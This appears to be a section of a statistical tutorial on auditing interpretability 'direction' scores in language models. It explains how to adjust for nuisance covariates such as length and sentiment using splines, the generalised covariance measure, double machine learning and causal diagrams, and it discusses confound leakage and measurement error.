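1. Regress the score on the covariates and keep the residuals. Do the same for the label.
2. Sort the texts into ten equal groups by length and plot the average residual of each group.
3. Look for a bend that appears in both plots, since a bend in only one of them does not bias the partial correlation.
4. Repeat for the other covariates. To look for an interaction, draw the sentiment plot separately for short and long texts.

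In the squared-length example, the score's residuals average about +1.0 in the shortest and longest tenths of the texts and −.44 in the two middle tenths. With 400 texts, these averages have standard errors of .12 to .17, so the curve is obvious. With 40 texts, each tenth has only four texts, and standard errors of .4 to .5 could easily hide the curve.

If the plot rises steeply and then flattens, replacing the token count with its logarithm may be enough, and this adds no coefficients to the model. A *spline* can fit more general curves. It divides a covariate's range at chosen points, called knots, and lets the slope change at each one. In the simplest version, a knot at *k* adds the term max(0, *L* − *k*), which is zero up to the knot and rises in a straight line after it. In the squared-length example, one knot at the average length lowers the partial correlation from .40 to .08. Three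 knots, at the average and one standard deviation on either side, lower it to .01. Cubic splines use smooth curves instead of line segments, and analysts often make them straight beyond the outermost knots, where there are few texts to fit.

A *generalized additive model* fits a smooth curve for each covariate at once:

*S* = *b*₀ + *b*_C *C* + *f*₁(log *L*) + *f*₂(*V*) + *e*

where *V* is sentiment. The software gives each curve plenty of knots and then adds a penalty for bending, usually choosing the strength of the penalty from the data. A curve that the data do not support shrinks towards a straight line. To get a partial correlation, fit one such model to the score and another to the label, using only the covariates, and correlate the residuals. The model assumes that the effects of the covariates add up, so it misses interactions unless the analyst includes them.

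Each extra term reduces precision as much as an extra covariate does. Suppose an audit uses four covariates, each with a four-coefficient spline, plus the six products of pairs of covariates, for 22 terms in all. With 40 texts, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of .50 widens from [.21, .71] with four linear terms to [.04, .78] with all 22. With 400 texts, the change is negligible. Letting every pair of splines interact would require 112 terms, too many for 40 texts but not for 400.

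An analyst can also try different shapes for the nuisance effects until one gives a favourable result. It is safer to specify any log transform, spline knots and interactions in the analysis plan, then report the linear and flexible estimates side by side. If the estimates differ greatly, the residual plots should show why.

### Predicting score and label on other folds

Machine learning can replace the hand-chosen curves. The analyst trains one model to predict the score from the covariates and another to predict the label, then correlates what the predictions miss. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, turned this into a test. For each text *i* with covariates *Z*ᵢ, multiply the two residuals:

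*R*ᵢ = [*S*ᵢ − *f̂*(*Z*ᵢ)] × [*C*ᵢ − *ĝ*(*Z*ᵢ)]

The *generalised covariance measure* is

*T* = √*n* × mean(*R*) / sd(*R*)

If the score and label are independent given the covariates and the predictions are accurate enough, *T* is approximately standard normal in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The denominator is the standard deviation of the products. The usual test of a partial correlation in effect uses the product of the two standard deviations instead, and it can fail if the noise is uneven. In an example from Shah and Peters, score and label are each the covariate multiplied by independent noise, so both vary more when the covariate is far from zero, although neither predicts the other. The products then have three times the variance that the usual test assumes, and the test gives a false alarm in about 26% of large samples instead of 5%. Uneven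 noise is likely in an audit because a score averaged over tokens tends to be less stable in short texts.

*T* also depends on the product of the two predictions' error variances, which has to shrink faster than 1/*n*. Suppose each error variance is 5% of the residual variance, and both predictions err in the same way on the same texts. With 400 texts, this shifts *T* by √400 × .05 = 1 and raises the false-alarm rate to about 17%. With 4,000 texts and no improvement in the predictions, the rate is about 89%, so a larger audit also needs a more accurate adjustment.

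*Double machine learning* uses the same residuals to estimate a weight, *θ*. It assumes that the score equals *θC* + *g*(*Z*) plus noise, where *g* can have any shape, and regresses the score's residuals on the label's. This is a flexible version of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell calculation. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combines an estimating equation that small prediction errors barely affect with *cross-fitting*, in which each prediction comes from a model trained on other folds.

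*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains why both the score and the label need adjusting for *Z*. If the analyst subtracts an estimate of *g*(*Z*) from the score alone and regresses the result on the raw label, any error in that estimate that correlates with the label biases *θ*. If the analyst also subtracts an estimate of the label given *Z* and regresses the score residuals on the label residuals, the bias depends, to a first approximation, only on the product of the errors in the two estimates.

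*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that predictions can remain biased even after they are made uncorrelated with a nuisance variable such as length. In the main constructed example, regressing the score on the label alone predicts .60*C*. Removing whatever length explains from this prediction leaves .60 times the label's residual. This result is uncorrelated with length, but the weight on the residual should be .48.

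Researchers differ on whether to fit and test on separate texts. Shah and Peters usually prefer to use the same texts for both, because a model predicts more accurately on the texts it was fitted to. That is reasonable for a spline with a few coefficients, but a flexible learner can overfit. Ahrens and colleagues simulated a related problem with 1,000 observations and 200 instruments (variables used to predict a treatment). Without cross-fitting, boosted trees were fitted and evaluated on the same observations. Their estimates had a bias of .37, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the bias was −.02 and the intervals contained the true value 95.9% of the time.

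Different random splits give different estimates, so Ahrens and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median. The choice of learner can matter far more. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 job postings on Amazon's MTurk to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job, adjusting for the text of the advertisement. Twelve learners gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of boosted trees, which predicted held-out data much better than the others, gave estimates from −.04 to −.06. An audit with a handful of covariates is an easier prediction problem, but it should still report the held-out R-squared for both score and label. It should also keep replies to the same prompt in the same fold, as Ahrens and colleagues did with jobs from the same recruiter.

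### No test is valid everywhere

Shah and Peters also proved that every such test needs assumptions about how the covariates relate to the score and label. Suppose the covariates are continuous, and a test gives false alarms in at most 5% of samples for every distribution in which score and label are independent given the covariates. Then it also detects any real dependence in at most 5% of samples, however many texts each sample contains, which is no better than ignoring the data and declaring a dependence at random 5% of the time.

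The proof starts from a case in which score and label are related even after conditioning on length, and constructs another in which they are not. It rounds the score and stores the digits far down the decimal expansion of length (Shah and Peters use binary digits). The exact length now determines the rounded score, so once length is known, the score adds no information about the label. But all three variables have barely changed, so a test that detects the original dependence will also give a false positive in the constructed case.

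In a simpler example from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025), two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third, so they appear directly related to anyone who does not know to look there.

A language model's score does not depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a covariate, so an auditor can reasonably assume smoother effects. The theorem implies that this assumption is unavoidable, so the report should state it. If a result is significant after adjustment with a four-coefficient spline, the score could be linked to the label, or the covariates could have an effect that the spline was not flexible enough to fit.

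The theorem does not apply to covariates with only a few values, such as whether a text contains a list, because the auditor can test texts with and without lists separately. Token counts are also discrete, but most audits have too few texts of any one length to test each length separately. Li and colleagues addressed this shortage by comparing pairs of sentences with equal token counts and pooling the pairs from many lengths.

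Another solution is to know how the label depends on the covariates. If researchers chose the deception prompts by coin toss, they know that no earlier property of a prompt predicts the label, and they can simulate more tosses to see what results chance alone produces. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) compared several tests on simulated data. All of them controlled false alarms when given the exact conditional distribution. When they had to learn it, all but the paper's own method had trouble with false alarms, power or both.

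He and colleagues argue that ordinary prediction errors cause most failures in practice, and their simulations support this. A more general relative of the generalised covariance measure gave too many false alarms under some settings when its regressions were trained on 200 points, but not when they were trained on 1,000. They also warn that splitting the sample does not solve the problem, because two separately trained models can miss the same nonlinearity.

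The generalised covariance measure can also miss a real dependence. It averages over all values of the covariates, so a score that correlates positively with the label in short texts and negatively in long ones can give a *T* near zero. Correlating the residuals separately in short, medium and long texts is a quick check for this.

### Confound leakage

Linear removal of a nuisance can also create a signal that a nonlinear classifier can use. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* with data on whether bank customers opened a term deposit. They used the outcome itself as the worst possible confound, regressed each feature on it, and trained a small decision tree on the residuals to predict the outcome for held-out customers. The AUC rose from .75 to .98, although removing the outcome from the features should have made prediction harder. It still rose, from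 .48 to .99, when they first shuffled each feature among the customers to destroy any real relationship with the outcome.

A 0/1 feature shows how this can happen. Suppose its average is .50 in one group and .51 in the other. Regressing it on group membership subtracts each group's average:

| Original value | Residual in group A | Residual in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −.50 | −.51 |
| 1 | .50 | .49 |

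The residual averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with group membership. But each of its four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree with three cuts can identify the group perfectly. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' datasets, a tree with 117 nodes had an AUC of .74 before removal, while a tree with five nodes reached .99 afterwards. Features measured in whole numbers, such as age in years, carry a similar risk.

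Skewed or two-peaked features can leak group membership even if they are continuous. Subtracting group averages can move one group's narrow peak into the gap between the other group's two peaks, where a decision tree can easily isolate it.

Using the outcome as the confound is an extreme case, but realistic confounds can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 speech features of 126 people. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from .71 to .86. Removing only the depression score, which correlated with the diagnosis at .61, raised it to .91. After the same removal, shuffled features reached .84. A clinic could have mistaken the higher AUC for a better diagnostic test.

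The shuffling check repeats the whole analysis after shuffling every feature separately. Performance above chance indicates leakage, but the check can miss some leaks. In one simulation, removing the confound raised the share of variance predicted from .29 to .42, although the feature and the outcome were related only because the confound affected both. The check missed this leak because the leak depended on how the feature and confound varied together. Shuffling within each level of the confound detected it.

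In the 2022 version, Hamdan and colleagues added another check, using the part of each feature that the confound predicts. They treat it as direct evidence of leakage if these parts predict the outcome better than the original features do. This inference is weak because the predicted parts are functions of the confound, so they carry its information about the outcome.

Later work suggests that leakage affects ordinary studies. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) used 264 speech features from 231 healthy adults to predict results on cognitive tests. A random forest predicted 26% of the variance in one timed task, and removing the effects of sex, age and education had improved the prediction. But in 20% of permutations, shuffled features did at least as well. They also saw signs of leakage with removal methods other than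 linear regression, so a more flexible adjustment may not prevent it.

A nuisance audit of a fixed score is much less exposed to this inflation. Hamdan and colleagues found none with linear models, because a straight line cannot separate groups whose values alternate, as they do in the table of residuals. The audit also trains no classifier on the adjusted data. It measures a single correlation using one score per text, so no model searches thousands of features for traces of the confound.

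The risk returns if the auditor trains a nonlinear probe on residual activations. After Sahoo and colleagues removed the effect of the source dataset, which was equivalent to the label, their linear probes fell to chance. A decision tree trained on the same residuals might have scored far above chance, and that result would have been just as uninformative. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise cautions that a concept can still be recoverable from edited activations even when a linear probe can no longer detect it.

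Rank-based measures need care even for a single score, because ranks are not linear. Regressing the 0/1 feature on group membership makes their correlation exactly zero, but raises the AUC for distinguishing the groups from about .50 to .75. Direction scores have many decimal places and rarely tie, so they would not leak group membership in this way, though a strongly skewed score could leak it to a lesser degree. An auditor who reports the AUC of a length-corrected score should therefore run the shuffling check on it.

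## Covariates that remove too little or too much

Even with exactly the right curves, a regression removes too little of a nuisance variable's effect if the variable is measured with error. Token counts are exact, but sentiment classifiers make mistakes, so adjusting for their output leaves some of the effect of sentiment in the score. Adjustment can also remove too much. If praise makes responses longer, subtracting the effect of length from a sycophancy score also subtracts some of the sycophancy.

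### What a noisy covariate leaves behind

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between texts. If random error accounts for 30% of the variance in a sentiment rating, the rating has a reliability of .70 and correlates with true sentiment at √.70, or about .84.

Suppose true sentiment correlates at .60 with both the score and the concept label, and is the only link between them. Score and label then correlate at .60 × .60 = .36, and adjusting for true sentiment would bring this to zero. But the sentiment rating correlates with each of them at only .60 × .84 = .50, so the partial correlation is

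(.36 − .252) / (1 − .252) = .14

More generally, if *ρ* is the correlation of the true nuisance with both score and label, and *α* is the reliability of its measure, adjustment leaves

*ρ*²(1 − *α*) / (1 − *αρ*²)

With 1,000 texts, a partial correlation of .14 has a 95% interval of about .08 to .20 and a p-value near .000005. The auditor would report a modest but secure link between the direction and the concept that is not explained by sentiment, even though no such link exists.

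| Reliability of sentiment rating | Partial correlation | False positives, 100 texts | 400 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| .90 | .05 | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| .80 | .10 | 17% | 52% | 89% |
| .70 | .14 | 30% | 82% | Over 99% |
| .50 | .22 | 59% | 99% | Over 99% |

Collecting more texts makes the false positives more frequent. The score correlates with the label among texts that have the same sentiment *rating*, and a test on a larger sample is more likely to detect this correlation. The mistake is to conclude that the correlation also holds among texts with the same actual sentiment.

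An auditor can create this problem even with an exact covariate, because cutting a continuous covariate into categories adds measurement error (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024, *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*). If the covariate in this example were length instead of sentiment, and the auditor recorded only whether each text was above or below the median length, the partial correlation would be .17. Using five equal groups, each with its own 0/1 indicator, would reduce it to .05.

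### Ice cream and swimming pools

Epidemiologists call this problem *residual confounding*. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrated it with 120 simulated summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The correlation between sales and deaths was .49. It fell to −.02 after adjusting for the recorded temperature, but only to .33 after adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .40. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions with the same settings, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths after adjusting for perceived heat.

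They also calculated error rates for situations typical of various sciences, assuming that the predictor of interest was as noisy as the covariate. When the nuisance correlated at .50 with both predictor and outcome, and there were 120 observations, the false-positive rate was 20% for a reliability of .40 and 9% for a reliability of .80. With correlations of only .20 but 30,000 observations, the rates for the same reliabilities were 76% and 25%. An auditor who labels texts automatically can easily reach 30,000 observations, so even a weak nuisance that is measured fairly well can produce a false positive.

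The error rate usually peaked at reliabilities between .3 and .7, because noise in the predictor of interest weakens its correlations with other variables, including the outcome. In the sentiment example, lowering the label's reliability to .70 as well reduces the spurious partial correlation from .14 to .12. If both measures were almost pure noise, there would be little spurious correlation to detect.

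If an auditor regresses a score on a sycophancy label and a warmth rating and finds that both weights are significant, the direction may still respond to only one property, because the label and the rating could both be noisy measures of it. Westfall and Yarkoni found that if each measure has a reliability of .80 and the property correlates with the score at .50, both weights will be significant in over 65% of samples of 300.

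A significant weight for one predictor and a nonsignificant weight for another doesn't show that the first matters more. When two predictors have equal partial correlations with the outcome, this pattern can appear in 50% to 65% of samples at the sample size where it is most common. The auditor should test the difference between the two partial correlations.

### Correcting for measurement error

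The simplest remedy is to average several ratings. If *k* ratings have equal reliability *α* and independent errors, their average has reliability

*kα* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*α*]

In the sentiment example, three ratings raise the reliability from .70 to .875 and lower the partial correlation to .07. Six ratings raise the reliability to .93 and lower the partial correlation to .04, which would still give false positives in 21% of samples of 1,000 texts.

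Repeated ratings from one model do not have independent errors, because the model tends to misread the same text in the same way. In the sycophancy audit in *The Granularity Gap*, four judge models each rated the same 1,200 responses three times. Differences between responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in the votes, so a single vote had a reliability of roughly .67. About half of the remaining variance came from differences between judges, and the rest from judges changing their answers on repetition. On these figures, averaging three votes from one judge raises reliability to about .75, while averaging one vote from each of three judges raises it to about .86.

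Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong property. The audit's main judge gave unanimous votes on about 98% of responses, but its sycophancy scores correlated at only .23 with the average human rating of 73 responses. This correlation probably understates the judge's accuracy, because the audit favoured responses on which the judge's votes disagreed and the human raters also agreed poorly with one another. But Yu and colleagues are right to separate random error from the question of whether a measure matches its target, since averaging more ratings cannot fix a sentiment classifier that scores sad subjects as negative tone.

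A *latent-variable model* treats true sentiment as an unobserved variable that influences several ratings. It estimates the error in each rating from the correlations among the ratings, then relates the score to the unobserved variable. Westfall and Yarkoni applied such models to data from 604 adults who had completed two personality questionnaires that both measured extraversion, and who had reported how often they did various activities. In ordinary regressions, the two extraversion scores often seemed to predict an activity independently of each other. In the latent-variable models they almost never did, as one would expect of two measures of the same trait.

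With only one rating per text, the analyst has to assume a reliability. In the sentiment example, the squared correlation of .252 between rating and score is too small by a factor equal to the reliability, and so is the product of the rating's correlations with score and label. Dividing by the assumed reliability corrects both:

| Assumed reliability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| .60 | −.10 |
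| .70 (true value) | 0 |
| .80 | .07 |
| 1.00 (no correction) | .14 |

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of reliabilities to see where the conclusion changes. In their personality data, two measures of agreeableness both predicted drug use only if their reliabilities were at least .92. The reliabilities estimated from the questionnaire items were .73 and .79, so the apparent finding did not hold up. An audit can report the reliability at which its own conclusion changes, which is more informative than one corrected figure based on a guess.

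The correction also requires more data, because how much of the association belongs to the nuisance is uncertain. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a nuisance that correlated .70 with the predictor. Detecting a true partial correlation of .30 with 80% power took about 80 observations if the covariate was measured without error, 180 if its reliability was .80, and 1,200 if its reliability was .40. Detecting a true partial correlation of .10 took 800 observations in the first case, 1,600 in the second, and well into the tens of thousands in the third.

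These remedies usually assume that errors in the covariate are unrelated to errors in the label. That assumption is doubtful if the same judge rates sycophancy and tone in one call, since a favourable impression of a reply can affect both ratings. Suppose again that score and label are linked only through sentiment, and that the label and the sentiment rating each have a reliability of .70. The partial correlation is .12 if their errors are independent, .02 if the errors correlate at .50, and −.05 if they correlate at .80. At .50, the uncorrected figure happens to be close to the true value of zero, and the standard reliability correction would change it to −.28. Yu and colleagues warn that with correlated errors one can't predict the direction of the bias without specifying how the errors arise. Using different judges for the label and the covariates makes independent errors more plausible.

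### Confounder, mediator, collider and component

A perfectly measured covariate can still be the wrong one to remove. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, explains the standard causal roles using diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In an audit, a covariate can have one of these roles or be part of the concept itself:

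| Role | Definition | Example | Effect of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confounder* | Influences both the concept and the score | A customer-service prompt makes replies more agreeable and adds stock phrases that raise the score | Removes a spurious link |
| *Mediator* | The concept influences it, and it influences the score | Praise makes a reply longer, and longer replies score higher | Removes part of the concept's effect |
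| *Collider* | Both the concept and the score influence it | A reply enters a review queue if its score is high or a judge labels it deceptive | Creates a spurious link |
| *Component* | Is part of what the concept means | Warm tone, if the definition of sycophancy includes it | Leaves a narrower concept |

Colliders are the least intuitive. Suppose 10% of replies have a high score, 10% have a deceptive label, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that every reply in the review queue has at least one of them. A queued reply without a high score must then have the label, so score and label correlate at −.90 within the queue. Auditing only the queued replies produces this correlation even if the regression includes no covariates. Rohrer gives the example of published research, which may show a trade-off between rigour and originality only because studies that lack both are rarely published.

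Whether a covariate is part of a concept depends on how the concept is defined, so no experiment can settle it. Suppose raters base their sycophancy labels equally on warm tone and agreement with the user, which are uncorrelated. Suppose also that a direction responds only to warmth, with a correlation of .60. Its score then correlates with the labels at .42, and adjusting for warmth reduces this to zero. The direction captures half of the concept if warmth is part of sycophancy; otherwise it captures none of it, and the labels need replacing too.

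An automatically constructed covariate can easily contain the concept the direction is meant to measure. *Detection != Reliable Control* tested whether empathy directions merely tracked surface features of the text. It used a classifier to compress a sentence embedding of each text into a single surface score, regressed the direction score on it, and found that the residuals still differed substantially between high- and low-empathy texts in all three models. But a sentence embedding also reflects meaning. If the classifier learned to separate high- from low-empathy texts, as seems likely, its surface score partly measures empathy, and the adjustment removed some of the concept. The surface score is also noisy, so the adjustment left some surface effects behind. The remaining difference could therefore understate or overstate what the direction detects beyond surface features.

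### The same numbers under every role

In the constructed example, where length correlates with the label at .40, adjusting for length alone lowers the label's weight from .60 to .48. This result is compatible with all of the roles:

| Role of length | How the correlations could arise | Meaning of the .48 |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Raters give long replies higher labels, and length raises the score | How the score changes with the label, free of the length bias |
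| Mediator | Sycophantic replies run longer, and length raises the score | The part of the concept's effect that bypasses length |
| Collider | The request for praise and the model's internal state before it replies both affect the reply's length | A distorted estimate of an effect that is really .60 |
| Component | Raters count effusive length as part of sycophancy | How the score relates to the rest of the concept |

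If length is a confounder, the label equals .40 times length plus noise; if it is a mediator, length equals .40 times the label plus noise. In both cases, the score equals .48 times the label plus .31 times length plus noise. The remaining .12 of the correlation between score and label is the product of .40 and .31. It is bias if length is a confounder, and a real effect of the concept, passing through length, if length is a mediator. If length is a collider, it equals .16 times the label plus .41 times the score plus noise. All three versions reproduce the correlations among score, label and length exactly, so neither a larger sample nor a significance test can distinguish them.

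The order of events can rule out some causal roles for a covariate. If the system prompt supplies the label, reply length can't confound that label, because the prompt was written before the reply. But when a judge assigns the label after reading the reply, length can influence it directly. Length can therefore change roles when an auditor replaces prompt-based labels with a judge's ratings.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 0.59 in its rubric score in one dataset, even when comparing answers to the same question scored by the same judge. This could reflect a bias towards length, but longer answers may also deserve more credit. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) tested the effect of length alone in an experiment. It doubled the length of climate disclosures from 100 companies by repeating the text, then had a language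 model score them again. The results suggested that length by itself did not raise the scores. However, a judge can detect repeated text, so it could still give higher scores to padding that looks like new material.

### Length as part of the effect

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist or data scientist. The role made the responses longer, so length is a clear case of a mediator. They also estimated the role's effect using only pairs of responses whose lengths were within about 20% of each other, and separately by adjusting for the difference in log length. The results below are for the Qwen family, where the role increased length the most. All measures are on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores better.

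| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +.965 | +.459 | +.357 |
| Procedural completeness | +.687 | +.225 | +.205 |
| Domain correctness | +.373 | +.305 | +.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +.333 | +.329 | +.121 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −.06 | +.05 | −.009 |

The .965 is the relevant figure for deciding whether to assign a role, because a reader who gets the longer response gets the whole gain in expert depth. The .357 helps answer whether the gain is more than verbosity. It doesn't show that length caused the other 63%, because the researchers set the role but not the length, and a model's knowledge of a subject could make its response both longer and deeper. As Rohrer explains, adjusting for a mediator can then introduce a new bias, even in an experiment. The pairs of similar length have a related weakness,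 because they over-represent tasks on which the role changed the response least.

Ji and colleagues conclude that roles lead to more unsupported details because they encourage elaboration. The drop of .06 is very weak evidence for this explanation, since the adjustment had hardly anything to remove. There is stronger evidence for the effect itself. In direct comparisons on this measure, a judge preferred the response with the role in only 22.4% to 35.7% of cases, depending on the model. Roles also lowered the odds of satisfying an explicit constraint, such as a ban on commas, and length does not explain this. The odds were .124 times as high with a role as without one, and .127 times after adjusting for length.

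The same adjustment can have different effects on two ratings of the same texts. The ablation in *Detection != Reliable Control* shortened the replies, and a GPT-4o judge rated their cognitive empathy 0.40 points lower on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for length and prompt reduced the drop to 0.13, which was not significant. A separate classifier's scores dropped by almost the same amount with and without that adjustment. The judge's ratings rose by 0.0067 points per additional word, while the classifier read only the first 64 tokens. Much of the judge's drop therefore probably came from how it rated length, though longer replies may also have expressed more understanding.

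### When praise takes fewer words

*The Granularity Gap* shows why a single rule for handling length can fail even within one concept. The correlation it reports between length and sycophancy was .178 overall, but ranged from .548 for appeals to authority to −.163 for demands for praise. It was positive in the other five prompt categories.

The audit treats this reversal as evidence against a pure length bias, because a judge that rewarded only length would produce positive correlations everywhere. The argument is sound, but some length bias could still exist in every category. Among demands for praise, for example, the bias could be outweighed by a tendency for honest replies to be longer, since declining to flatter someone often takes an explanation.

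A single adjustment for length would suit neither of the extreme categories. If length and sycophancy vary about equally in every category, subtracting the overall slope of .178 leaves a slope of about .37 for appeals to authority. For demands for praise, it changes the slope from −.16 to −.34, strengthening the dependence on length. An auditor could instead fit a separate slope for each category, which would remove the linear dependence but not show whether it was bias or sycophancy. The audit recommends a new study that holds length constant by design.

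### How much to adjust for

Researchers disagree about how to choose covariates when their roles are uncertain. One approach is to adjust for every measured variable. Length adjustment, for instance, is becoming routine in language model evaluation. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lowers the scores of open-ended answers that are longer than the median length of the models' default answers and raises the scores of shorter ones. This makes comparisons between verbose and terse models fairer, but it also penalizes an answer whose extra length consists of useful clinical detail.

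The best argument for broad adjustment is that omitting a confounder causes bias, and analysts rarely know enough to draw the correct causal diagram. The online textbook *39 Controls* traces this approach to standard works by Imbens and Rubin and by Angrist and Pischke, which often recommend adjusting for variables that precede the treatment and correlate with both treatment and outcome. Matching methods typically include every such variable. This argument supports adjusting for a prompt's topic, which precedes the reply, but not for the reply's length or tone.

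The alternative is to draw a causal diagram and adjust only for the covariates it shows are needed. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) illustrates the rule with small diagrams. The covariates should block every path that creates a non-causal association between treatment and outcome, without blocking the treatment's effect or opening new paths through colliders. The paper also shows that adjusting even for a variable that precedes the treatment can make the estimate worse.

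One such case is *M-bias*, named after the shape of its diagram. Suppose a user's chatty style makes replies more sycophantic and adds emojis, while the app's default style adds emojis and raises the score. The label and the score are unrelated, but both correlate with the number of emojis. If all four arrows have a strength of .50, both correlations are .25, and adjusting for emojis creates a partial correlation of −.07 between score and label. Failing to adjust for an ordinary confounder with two arrows of .50 leaves a spurious correlation of .25. Because M-bias passes through four arrows, it is usually smaller than the bias from omitting a confounder with arrows of similar strength, which favours broad adjustment.

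*Bias amplification* is harder to dismiss. Suppose an instruction to flatter the user raises the label by .60 and can affect the score only through the concept. An unmeasured emotional topic raises both label and score by .50, and the concept has no effect on the score. Regressing the score on the label gives a spurious weight of .25. Adjusting for the instruction increases it to .25 / .64 = .39, because the adjustment removes the differences in sycophancy that the researcher created deliberately, and the topic accounts for a larger share of those that remain. An auditor should therefore adjust for features of a prompt that could affect the score in other ways, and leave out an instruction that affects it only by changing the concept.

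Diagrams are most useful for covariates that arise after the concept, because correlations alone cannot identify them. An analyst can also adjust for a mediator by accident. Suppose an auditor decides that length carries part of the effect of sycophancy and leaves it out of the regression, but still adjusts for formatting. In the constructed example, length and formatting correlate at .80, so the label's weight falls from .60 to .50 anyway. Cinelli and colleagues warn that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly controls for the mediator itself.

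Pearl, who developed these diagrams, complains that leading statisticians rejected them as "non-scientific ad-hockery" and attributes the resistance largely to inertia. A better objection is that the conclusions depend on missing arrows. Omitting the arrow from length to the judge's label means assuming that the judge has no length bias, and the data may not reveal the mistake. Rohrer accepts that such assumptions are very strong, but regressing on every available covariate also requires causal assumptions, because it treats length as something to remove whether or not anyone has drawn an arrow.

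Whether to adjust for length depends partly on the purpose of the audit. An auditor testing whether a sycophancy direction merely detects length needs to compare texts of equal length, even if length is a mediator. But adjusting for a mediator gives the wrong answer if the auditor wants to know how much the score rises when replies become sycophantic. Rohrer recommends reporting results under several plausible sets of assumptions. In the constructed example, an audit could report .60 as the total effect if length is a consequence of sycophancy, and .48 as the effect if length is a confounder.

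## What a residual association does and does not support

In the constructed example, length and formatting explain .257 of the variance in the direction score, leaving a *residual variance* of .743. The concept label explains a further .187 of the total variance. This remaining relationship between the label and the score is the *residual association*, which is .50 when expressed as a partial correlation. The three predictors together leave .556 of the variance unexplained.

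Evidence that the score tracks the concept has to come from the residual association between them, not from the amount of residual variance. If the nuisances explain only 26% of the variance in the score, the other 74% need not come from the concept. Scores from a vector of random numbers, for example, might barely correlate with length or formatting, so nearly all their variance would be residual, yet they need not track any concept.

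Some of the unexplained .556 may come from unlisted nuisances, such as topic, and some from other concepts. For example, a deception direction might also respond to fiction. Some of it is noise, meaning incidental details such as which of two synonyms the model happened to write. This noise is not measurement error, since the same text always gets the same score.

The remaining variance in the score may reflect differences in the concept that the label misses. Suppose a score tracks a normally distributed concept perfectly, but raters mark each text only as above or below the median. The score and label then correlate at .80, so the label leaves 36% of the score's variance unexplained, even though all of that variance comes from the concept. Importance shares that add up to one by construction, as in the ICON study, do not show this unexplained variance.

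### From the association to the concept

To get from a partial correlation of .50 to "the direction reads the concept", an auditor needs six premises:

1. The list of covariates is complete. No unlisted property affects the score and also correlates with the label among texts with the same listed covariates.
2. The covariates are well measured.
3. The regression has the right form, so it captures any curve, threshold or interaction that score and label share.
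4. The nuisances are neither part of the concept nor consequences of it.
5. The estimate is stable, and would hold up in new texts that played no part in building the direction.
6. The label is valid: it marks the concept rather than, say, what a judge happens to like.

Omitting a nuisance variable, measuring one noisily or fitting the wrong curve usually leaves some nuisance in the residual association and makes it too large. Adjusting for part of the concept usually makes it too small. If the labels are invalid, the score may closely track whatever the raters were marking instead of the concept.

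An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure that all six are true. If one is false, the direction might still measure the concept, but the regression would no longer be a good reason to think so.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran into several of these problems in one project. Kirin studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token, and tried to predict from the first 48 tokens of an answer whether it would be correct. On 1,164 logic questions, adding the model's activations as predictors raised the AUC by .153 over token confidence alone (the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote).

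The list omitted question difficulty. When Kirin added six features of the question, such as prompt length and proof depth, the gain fell to .053, with an interval from −.006 to .109. Part of the drop may come from a change in how Kirin combined the predictors. For this smaller estimate, whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the software broke ties when assigning questions to folds. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders.

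In a separate test on school mathematics problems, many answers were labeled wrong because the token limit cut them off. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin's software could read were correct. A probe trained on the original labels could therefore succeed partly by detecting which answers were going to be long.

Even without any of the six premises, score and label correlate at .50 in the audited texts after linear adjustment for length and formatting as measured. If the estimate is stable, the same holds for new texts of the same kind. Length and formatting together predict 16% of the variance in the label, and adding the score raises this to 37%. A team that sorts similar replies for human review would therefore benefit from the score whatever it represents, at least until the mix of replies changes.

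### From no association to no concept

An audit of one direction can never establish that the model does not represent a concept. A partial correlation near zero is at most evidence that this direction is unrelated to the concept. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the readings of a truth direction fitted only to conversations with an ally collapsed at one layer, but a direction fitted to a mixture of conversations still recovered the truth perfectly at that layer.

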